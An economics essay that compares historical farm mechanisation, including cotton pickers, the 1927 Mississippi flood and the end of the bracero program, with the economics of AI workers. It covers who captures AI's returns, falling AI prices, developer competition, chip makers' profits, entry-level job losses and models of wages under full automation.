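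The table's percentages leave out the Soil Bank, which paid growers to put cotton land under grass in 1956–58 and again in 1964. In those years hand-picked cotton fell at least one and a half times as fast as usual. The payment was close to what an average acre would have earned after expenses, so landowners kept about the same income without growing cotton, while the people who would have picked it got nothing.

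The cotton picker's savings also varied by region. In 1953 machine picking cost western growers 5.8 cents a pound, compared with 13.4 cents by hand. In the Mississippi Delta the machine saved only 2.2 cents, and in the Southeast it cost half a cent more than hand picking. Cotton prices fell 16 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964, partly because western growers expanded and partly because of competition from foreign cotton and synthetic fibers. Southeastern growers faced the lower price for years before a machine could reliably lower their costs, like the farmers in the wheat example who kept their horses.

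### Planters who lost their workers

In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross housed nearly half of the flooded region's Black population in camps that local white planters effectively controlled. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back, and the National Guard whipped men who tried to escape. Many families left anyway, some for Chicago and other Northern cities.

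Hornbeck and Naidu use the flood to study how landowners respond when workers leave for reasons unrelated to machines. They compare flooded and unflooded counties within the same state, using 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it stayed lower for decades. Total population hardly changed, because white families moved in. Planters had to replace their cheapest workers with people who cost more.

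The table shows how a completely flooded county changed after 1925 compared with a similar unflooded one, after allowing for differences in location, soil and terrain.

| | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of farm equipment | −7% | +46% | +124% |
| Land in farms | −2% | +23% | +157% |
| Land value per acre of farmland | −4% | −10% | −26% |
| Land value per acre of the county | −11% | +6% | +49% |

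None of the differences for 1930 is statistically clear. Landowners in flooded counties later bought far more machinery, but the price of their land did not jump. Land value per acre of farmland and per acre of the county diverge because owners cleared and plowed new fields. These fields were probably poorer than the old ones, which lowers the average value of farmland. Clearing them raised the value of the county's land as a whole, so part of the later increase per county acre reflects money that owners had spent.

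If planters had expected to gain by replacing workers with machines, land prices should have risen soon after 1927. Hornbeck and Naidu rule out a large immediate increase, and reported profits did not rise at the Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations. This fits the planters' efforts to keep their workers. Laws against hiring away another planter's labor and the threat of violence had held Black workers' pay below what they could earn elsewhere, and land prices presumably reflected that advantage to planters. Machinery made up for some of what planters lost, but it did not make them richer than before.

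The flood itself might have lowered land prices by damaging fields or frightening buyers, but Hornbeck and Naidu argue that owners repaired most damage quickly and that crop yields changed little. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no similar loss of Black population or surge in machinery purchases. The 1930s and 1940s are harder to interpret than the first years after the flood because New Deal money reached the same counties, but the results hold when Hornbeck and Naidu account for it.

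### Tomatoes after the braceros

California growers lost workers when Congress let the bracero program end after 1964, partly on the argument that it kept American farmworkers' wages down. The program, an agreement between the United States and Mexico that began in 1942, let Mexican men work on American farms under temporary contracts. Employers had to meet federal standards for pay, housing and transport, which would have made braceros expensive to hire if enforced, but Grove and Heinicke note that the Department of Labor did little to enforce them in the early 1950s.

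Researchers at the University of California had by then developed a machine that harvested a whole tomato plant at once, and a tougher tomato that ripened evenly enough for machine harvesting. Growers had bought few of the machines while braceros were available. By the end of the 1960s, machines harvested nearly all of the California tomatoes grown for canning and sauce.

Ending the bracero program did not raise farm wages. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found that wages rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on braceros than in states that had used few or none. Growers adopted machines where suitable ones existed and cut back production of some crops where they didn't. State averages could hide a raise in a particular valley or crop, but they make the broad increase that supporters of ending the program had expected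 unlikely.

A machine that is already for sale limits how far wages can rise. Suppose it costs $9 to pick a ton of tomatoes by hand and $10 by machine. If half the pickers leave, the others can ask for up to $10 a ton before growers switch, an increase of 11 percent. If no machine exists, growers have to raise pay until enough pickers come back or until the crop is no longer worth growing. In 1965, American tomato pickers were bargaining over pay when a harvester was nearly ready to replace them.

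Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether the tomato harvester was worth developing once the pickers' losses were counted. They compared the savings in harvesting costs with the money spent on research and development and found a very high return. The return remained favorable after they subtracted hypothetical compensation for part of the displaced workers' lost wages. As with the farmhands of the 1910s, the people who gained could have compensated the people who lost, but nothing required them to.

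### Land, other jobs and public money

In the South, landownership made the clearest difference in who gained. Between 1930 and 1950, according to Fligstein, the number of white tenants fell by about 416,000 and Black tenants by about 313,000, roughly half of each group. Over the same years, the number of white owners rose by 160,000, or 18 percent, and Black owners by only 8,000, or 8 percent. Owners could also expect price supports to raise the value of their land, which tenants could not sell.

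Workers did best when other employers wanted them before the machine arrived. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang 2024) compares Southern counties whose earlier migrants gave them stronger or weaker ties to the Northern places that attracted people between 1940 and 1970. Counties with stronger ties lost more people and adopted more tractors. From 1970 to 2010, each step up in exposure through these ties was also associated with about 8 percent more manufacturing jobs and 15 percent larger manufacturing payrolls, which implies roughly 7 percent higher pay per worker. Out-migration therefore seems to have helped some of those who stayed, unlike the departure of the braceros. The results may differ because Southern workers could move into growing local industries, while the studies of braceros look only at farm wages.

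Grove and Heinicke suspect that the people left behind in the old cotton counties, where rural poverty is still severe, were often those least able to find other work. They also mention that Black Southerners may have gained in the long run in ways not reflected in wages, because landowners who no longer needed a large supply of cheap labor had less reason to defend segregation or oppose federal welfare programs.

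Public money mostly benefited farm owners. The government paid cotton growers to leave land idle and supported the price of the cotton they did grow. A 1946 law doubled funds for agricultural research, some of which went into developing machines, chemicals and cotton varieties that could replace field hands altogether. New Deal programs lent money to some poor farm families, but proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farmworkers failed.

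## Who is likely to keep the returns on AI workers?

An AI worker is an AI system that does tasks a company would otherwise pay an employee to do. Much like a farmer with a new tractor, a company that starts using one lowers its costs, but its competitors can get the same technology. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the company's extra profit will usually be short-lived. The largest profits in late 2026 went to the maker of the chips that AI runs on. It is much less clear whether AI developers can earn lasting profits.

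### Matching the groups

An AI worker runs on a model, a program that a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has trained on huge amounts of data. Companies usually pay the developer for each use. The developer needs data centers full of specialized chips, which use a lot of electricity.

| On the farm | Today | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor buyers | Companies that deploy AI workers | They mostly rent, so they aren't stuck with an old machine |
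| Tractor makers | Model developers | A developer can also sell the finished work, in competition with its own customers |
| Landowners | Owners of scarce chips, power and sites | Factories can make more chips, but nobody can make more farmland |
| Food buyers | Customers for the finished work | People want only a little more food when it gets cheaper, but they may want much more software |

Renting makes an early lead harder to keep. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1918 had a machine that the neighbors lacked, but companies that rent AI can all switch to the newest model at about the same time. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied 277 applications that buy AI through an online marketplace. They found that a leading new model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace.

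Tractors also replaced horses and farmhands outright, but AI may not replace workers in the same way. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, argued in February 2026 that AI will more often work best alongside an expert. Experts who are hard to replace could then claim part of the gain.

### One AI worker over five years

Suppose an AI worker costs $20,000 to set up and $10,000 a year to run, and does work that sells for $100,000 a year. If that price never changed, the owner would earn $450,000 over five years, before subtracting the set-up cost. The table shows what happens if the price falls 40 percent a year as competitors set up their own AI workers.

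| Year | Price of the work | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $36,000 | $26,000 |
| 4 | $21,600 | $11,600 |
| 5 | $12,960 | $2,960 |
| Total | $230,560 | $180,560 |

The owner earns about $181,000, more than three quarters of it in the first two years. Customers pay about $231,000 for work that would otherwise have cost them $500,000.

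A competitor that starts a year later earns half as much, about $91,000, by the end of the fifth year. One that starts in the fourth year earns $14,560, which doesn't cover the set-up cost unless that cost has fallen too.

Competition alone wouldn't push the price as low as $12,960, because a newcomer needs about $14,000 a year to break even, including $4,000 a year for the set-up cost spread over five years. The price could fall below about $14,000 only if AI workers got cheaper to set up or run. If running costs also fell 40 percent a year, the owner would earn about $207,500 before the set-up cost.

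The result depends heavily on how quickly the price falls.

| Yearly fall in the price of the work | Earned over five years | Share earned in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | 40% |
| 10% | $359,510 | 47% |
| 40% | $180,560 | 78% |
| 71% | $109,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the owner shuts the AI worker down after two years because its work then sells for less than the worker costs to run. The 40 and 71 percent rates are two recent estimates of how fast AI itself is getting cheaper.

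### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a margin of error from about 10 to 59 percent. The study rated models using 4,605 scores on standard tests and compared the ratings with 21,024 posted prices.

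The fall came entirely from new models that could do more for a similar price. Prices of models already on sale fell only about 7 percent a year. Half of the total decline happened in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues estimate a fall of 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026. They start a year earlier and give more weight to heavily used models, which probably explains part of the difference.

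Other methods give even faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls by 80 to 90 percent a year. This kind of estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, so it describes a buyer who always switches to the best deal. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about 74 percent a year. That figure doesn't adjust for ability, so part of the decline could come from the arrival of many small, cheap models.

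The owner of an AI worker cares more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of a token, and a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens. Zhu finds no clear fall in the price per completed task, but had to assume that each model always used as many tokens per task as it did in mid-2026. Zhu also cites a study by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

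These studies all measure what a company pays for AI, but not what it can charge its customers, which depends on how many competitors use AI and how easily customers can switch. Cheaper AI helps the company at first by lowering its running costs, but later hurts it by making it easier for others to compete. The price of the finished work could therefore fall much more slowly than the price of AI at first and catch up later.

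### What developers earn

Most of the companies that made tractors left the business within a few years, and AI models lose market share even faster. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can change models by editing one line of code. They define a frontier model as one whose ability at launch is in the top tenth of models on sale. The typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent of it a year later. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

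Rivals did this mostly by releasing better models. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about a tenth of the usual price, but other developers' posted prices barely moved.

A developer therefore has little time to recover its costs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model that cost $1 billion to develop and earns a 60 percent margin must reach annualized sales of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion about a month after launch.

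These figures overstate the danger to a company as a whole. Customers on OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data. The market also grew so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less on the platform than it did at the start, despite its much smaller share.

Developers also keep customers better than their individual models do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of its rivals, the lead takes 12 to 17 months to halve. The extra revenue shows no measurable decline within a year. A developer can apparently keep its position, but only by continually paying for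 new models, much like a farmer on the treadmill.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a $974 million profit in the second quarter. Without stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so customers were already getting some of the gain.

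OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and had an operating loss of $13.5 billion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). At the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its plans. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes this partly to a poorly received model. Google was gaining customers at the time, and Amazon had just released its first open-weight model.

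OpenAI opened up this market with ChatGPT in 2022, but its growth has stalled, which suggests that an early lead doesn't protect a developer for long. Anthropic's adjusted profit suggests that selling AI can be profitable, at least while demand is growing this fast.

### Owners of scarce chips

Chips and data centers have been scarce, and much of the money customers spend on AI goes to their owners. The table compares the latest quarter for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

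| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | −$13.5 billion |

Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, up from 63 cents a year earlier. Its net income rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion. The estimate of tractor makers' profits in 1955 is based on the assumption that they kept 15 cents of each dollar farmers spent on new machines. Nvidia's operating profit was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Nvidia also sells to many other companies, including the big cloud providers.

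Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to the owners of computing capacity. The investment research site Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. This implies that the spending rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, so about four fifths of the increase went to computing and infrastructure. Some of the spending was for developing new models, so the ratio doesn't measure the profit on each sale.

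*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity it rented on short notice. Anthropic says this capacity costs much more than what it buys under multi-year contracts. Similarly, a farmer would have to pay high rent for the last available field in the county.

As factories produce more chips, chips become less like farmland and customers get more of the gain. Suppose the elasticity of demand for AI work is 1. If a chip shortage holds the elasticity of supply at 0.25, then by the formula for dividing a fall in cost, customers get 20 percent of the saving, and sellers and the owners of scarce inputs keep 80 percent. If the elasticity of supply rises to 4 as factories catch up, customers get 80 percent.

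Supply shows some signs of growing. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to a summary of its November filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter. That would still be a very high margin, and one small expected decline is weak evidence that it will disappear.

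Sites with plenty of electricity are a closer match to farmland, because good locations are limited and a new grid connection can take years. The site owners' gains are harder to trace, since a data center operator usually charges one price for the site, the power and the chips together.

Developers are trying to avoid high rents by signing contracts years ahead. As of its November 2026 filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The contracts will protect it from rising prices if computing stays scarce. But if computing becomes plentiful, Anthropic could end up like the farmers who bought land on credit in 1920 and still owed the old price after land had become much cheaper.

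### Companies that put AI to work

Large companies that use AI heavily tend to be more profitable, but there is little evidence that AI is the reason. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score how far about 500 of the largest American companies had adopted AI in each year from 2016 to 2025, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business.

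Technology companies with no reported use of AI had an average net profit margin of 14.4 percent. The average was 12.4 percent for those adding AI to particular products and 17.4 percent for those using it most deeply. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve, which could arise because companies have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. Only nineteen companies outside the technology sector used AI that deeply, too few for a useful comparison.

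Yu and colleagues found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, which would be surprising if AI workers had raised these companies' profits. They don't claim that AI caused the higher margins. Since 2023 the deepest users have included Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products or the means to run them, so their profits are weak evidence of what happens to a company that only buys AI.

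Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the answers don't reflect the stronger models released later in 2026.

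A survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that most companies had only bought subscriptions. Executives reported productivity gains that had not yet appeared in revenue, which Baslandze and colleagues think is probably due to a delay. The typical company was investing little in new equipment.

A firm's competitors can buy the same AI subscription within days. A shortage of credit may have held back Corn Belt farmers who wanted tractors, but it won't hold back these competitors. An advantage is more likely to last if it comes from something competitors can't rent, such as good internal records, loyal customers or a business large enough to spread the cost of reorganizing.

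*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how companies use ChatGPT, warns that AI could widen the gaps between companies even when they can all buy the same models. Larger companies, and those with more assets such as software and know-how, may adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better. Many of the tractor owners who gained most used their machines to farm more land, and a company with AI workers could similarly take on more customers. If the $20,000 set-up cost in the example pays for connecting the AI to the company's records, a company with ten times as much work may not have to pay ten times as much for set-up.

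Like the early tractor owners, a company that leads after adopting AI early may already have been ahead. In most industries, too few competitors have adopted AI to show whether AI itself gives a company a lasting lead.

### How much innovators usually keep

Past inventors kept very little of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the surplus from their innovations after the Second World War, and concluded that most of the benefit went to consumers. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that innovators captured about 7 percent at first, but competition then reduced their share. Customers continued to benefit for as long as people used the invention.

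Nordhaus used this result to question the stock prices of internet companies in the late 1990s. Their value rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus could come close to justifying this rise only by assuming that productivity growth in the new industries had tripled and that the companies could keep 90 percent of the surplus.

The same test applies to AI. Landymore puts Anthropic's value at its November 2026 stock market debut at $1.5 trillion. An investor who wants a 5 percent return would need the company to eventually earn about $75 billion a year. If Anthropic kept 2.2 percent of the surplus it created, it would have to create about $3.4 trillion of surplus a year, roughly a tenth of US output. If it kept 7 percent, it would have to create about $1.1 trillion. Investors must expect either that AI will produce an enormous gain or that its developer will keep a much larger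 share than innovators usually do.

Nordhaus's figure averages half a century of very different inventions, many of them easier to copy than a leading AI model. A few companies in a concentrated industry could do much better.

### Will a few developers dominate?

The best argument that AI developers will earn lasting profits is that very few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for these models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. This is because training a model costs far more than serving another customer. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $1,000.

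One model can also do many kinds of work, which spreads the cost further. In a later article, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that these economies of scale could tip the market toward a few of them. They also worry about developers combining with their computing suppliers or with companies that sell applications built on their models.

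Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among models behind the frontier, and the falling price of older levels of ability supports this. The evidence on competition at the frontier is mixed. Anthropic has committed to spending far more than most companies could, and the ten best-selling models on OpenRouter take 88 percent of paid revenue in a typical week, though the top ten changes often.

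*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, points out that a concentrated market can still be competitive. The largest sellers may be the most efficient. Their prices and profits over several years would be better evidence of market power than their share of sales. So far, the prices of existing models have held fairly steady, but developers have had to spend so much on the next model that they haven't been reliably profitable.

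If one developer had the only model good enough for a job, companies that deploy AI workers would gain little from them. Suppose the developer in the five-year example raised the cost of running the AI worker from $10,000 to $50,000 a year. The owner would earn $60,000 over the first two years and nothing after that, and the developer would take most of the earnings the owner lost.

Open-weight models limit how much a developer can charge, just as cheap horses limited the price of a tractor. If a company could run a downloaded model for $10,000 a year and spend another $5,000 a year correcting the model's extra mistakes, it would have no reason to pay any developer more than about $15,000 a year.

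## What changes if AI can replace most human labor?

Tractors replaced labor in one industry over about forty years. Farms needed fewer workers because people did not eat much more when food got cheaper, but factories and offices were hiring for most of that time. AI could replace labor in many industries at once, including those that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

English textile workers experienced both situations. Spinning machines put many home spinners out of work in the late eighteenth century, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, and many spinners took up weaving. The power loom arrived about a generation later. One loom could produce as much cloth as 10 to 20 home weavers, and the new factories needed few workers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100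 in 1820.

### Fewer openings for new office workers

So far, AI seems to have affected hiring more than layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers retrain. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average.

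The researchers caution that higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The result also depends on which jobs they count and which years they use to set the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier counted twice as many missing jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services alone. Levanon doubts that pandemic hiring explains the gap, because these industries had only just returned to their old trend by late 2022 and the gap has widened since. RAISE US has its own ties to the industry through partners that include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

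Comparing jobs is more informative than looking at a trend line. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole company, such as a fall in sales. The losses came mostly in jobs where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

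A Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), reports a similar result. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. Few companies could have reorganized around ChatGPT within months, and interest rates had risen sharply during 2022.

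The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that young graduates are struggling because employers everywhere are hiring less, not because of AI. That can't easily explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than other jobs at the same company. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) finds that where AI exposure was 10 percentage points higher, demand was 11 percent lower for entry-level roles and 7 percent higher for others. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment but may be partly responsible for graduates' difficulties. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

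Low overall unemployment can hide large job losses in one part of the workforce. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) compares office work with manufacturing, which lost 3 million jobs, or 18 percent, between 2000 and 2006. Unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2006, but most of the factory jobs never came back.

### People and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the 1960s and again in the early 1980s. The early part of the horses' history is reassuring. In 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the cities that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But railways carried far more people and goods than coaches had, and horses took them to and from the stations. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States,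 the number of horses and mules grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026).

Before 1900, each new machine did only part of a horse's work and often created more work for horses in the rest, so people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. Tractors, cars and trucks eventually did nearly all of a horse's work, and the number of horses collapsed.

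People who compare workers to horses argue that both recovered from past inventions because machines could do only some of their tasks, so they moved to the others. If AI and robots could do all human tasks, workers' long record of recovery would be no more reassuring than horses' record was in 1900.

Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the idea that even if AI is better than people at everything, it makes sense for people to do whatever they are least bad at and leave AI free for the rest. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If AI can do a person's most valuable hour of work for $1, no employer will pay the person more than $1 for it. Horses could still plow in 1955, but on most farms their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them. Cheaper feed didn't save them, because they also needed shelter and the farmer's time. Similarly, cheap goods made by AI might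 do little for a worker whose rent is rising.

### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht argues that demand for human work would collapse only if people stopped spending money on anything that took human work to make, ship, sell or maintain. When AI makes one thing cheaper, customers can spend the savings on something else, which may need more workers.

Customers may also buy more of the cheaper product. Suppose AI halves both the labor needed for a product and its price. If the elasticity of demand is 2, people buy four times as much and employment doubles. If the elasticity is 0.25, they buy about 19 percent more and employment falls by about 40 percent. Tractors were closer to the second case, while early power looms were closer to the first, and textile employment grew for decades until people had about as much cloth as they wanted.

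According to Albrecht, workers receive 67 percent of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. As factory goods became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending toward services, which employ more people for each dollar. Research on many countries attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, not changing prices. In one experiment, people valued an artwork made by a person 44 percent more when they were its only buyer, compared with 21 percent more for an artwork made by AI.

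Albrecht calculates that some demand for labor would survive even in an extreme case. Suppose people spend 85 percent of their money on things that need no human work and 15 percent on things like elder care and live performance, where 30 percent of the price pays for labor. Workers would then receive at least 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

That is a very low floor. If workers now receive about 60 percent of income, the economy would have to grow thirteenfold for total wages to stay the same, which would take about 130 years at 2 percent growth a year. Farms in 1960 still had about a tenth as many horses as at the peak, so demand for horses didn't fall to zero either, although Albrecht treats it as if it did. A similar fall in demand for human work would be a disaster even though some demand would remain.

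The economist Philip Trammell, whose argument Albrecht discusses, expects the share of spending that goes to human work to keep shrinking as AI offers more alternatives. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market similarly fell from half to less than a fifth, although many people still like it. Going to a concert also means giving up an evening of AI-made entertainment that might be better.

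The disagreement is about whether customers just want a service or want a person to provide it. The long shift toward services can't settle this, because for most of that time only people could provide them. The art experiment separates the two, but it reveals little about whether people would pay extra for a human accountant. The comparison with horses assumes that buyers will rarely care who did the work and that AI will become good and cheap enough at every kind of job. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet strongly support either assumption.

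Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. People whose work is worth little could still live well if they had some other income, so it matters who would receive the money that no longer goes to wages.

### Wages when machines can do any job

If anyone can copy an AI worker cheaply, competition pushes the price of its work down toward the cost of running it. Income then goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, energy or land, and to people with skills whom customers insist on hiring. Economic models differ mainly in their assumptions about what will stay scarce.

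Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. Machines can do any task below a computing threshold that rises over time. Doing more of one task is worth little without more of the others, so workers earn high wages as long as there are too few of them for the tasks that machines can't do.

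Suppose there are four machines for every worker, and a machine does as much as a person on any task it can do. Machines then make up 80 percent of the economy's capacity for work. Once they can do more than 80 percent of tasks, the remaining tasks are too few to keep everyone busy. Some people have to work alongside machines on the same tasks, and competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns. With *K* machines and *L* workers, this happens when the automated share of tasks passes

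*K* / (*K* + *L*).

Building more machines raises this limit, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 machines per worker and 61 percent of tasks automated, which puts the limit at 82 percent. By their numbers, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level if investment doesn't keep up. The table shows the results of four simulations.

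| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks quickly, then a long series of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

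In the last case, investment catches up and people become scarce again. Something similar happened to American farmhands, who had few alternatives in the early 1930s and many more after World War II. But wages in this case take nine years to recover, which is a long time for workers to wait.

In this model, a fully automated economy grows 18 percent a year, or thirteenfold in about 16 years. Wages fall and do not recover, so workers would gain from that growth only if they owned some of the machines. Wages could rise again if AI also sped up research enough to make all inputs more productive, which Korinek and Suh explore separately.

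Limited supplies of land and minerals make things worse for workers. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input to their model that earns a tenth of all income. Each new machine then has less of this input to work with, so investment eventually slows. Even when machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages in their model peak after about ten years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25 years.

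Customers or governments could keep wages up by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of them. They also expect the owners of computing power to earn unusually high returns only until supply catches up, though that could take a long time. If they are right, land and minerals would hold their value better than chips.

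### What a worker saves in computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any job, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. In the model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, though some people may work alongside it. People may keep some of the work that the economy can grow without, possibly including crafts and hospitality, but mostly because it pays too little to be worth automating.

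A person's wage then depends on how much computing power it would take to do the same work. If $30 of computing could do an hour of an accountant's work, accountants earn $30 an hour. A job that AI never takes over pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise companies would automate it. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

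Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. The argument is that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and they would do so if wages outside it fell below what they could earn there.

This result differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two models start from different places. In Restrepo's model, people work without computing power before AGI, and labor is the only input. Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that nearly triple their earnings, then fall back to about what they could earn without machines. In practice, people in a zone without AI would also need land, buildings and tools, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if other inputs are scarce. Wages and the income from those inputs combined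 would still not fall, but this wouldn't help workers who own no land.

The transition also depends on what limits automation. If the main limit is computing power, wages change gradually and people have time to move between jobs. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, companies can adopt each breakthrough at once, and some workers suddenly lose much of their income while others become temporarily scarce and earn more.

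### Could nearly all income go to owners?

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that full automation would end the process by which investment has raised wages. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so when rich people invested more in the past, their returns fell and wages rose. If robots could do the workers' part, investment would stay profitable and its owners would eventually receive almost all income. The essay assumes full automation and does not predict when it will happen.

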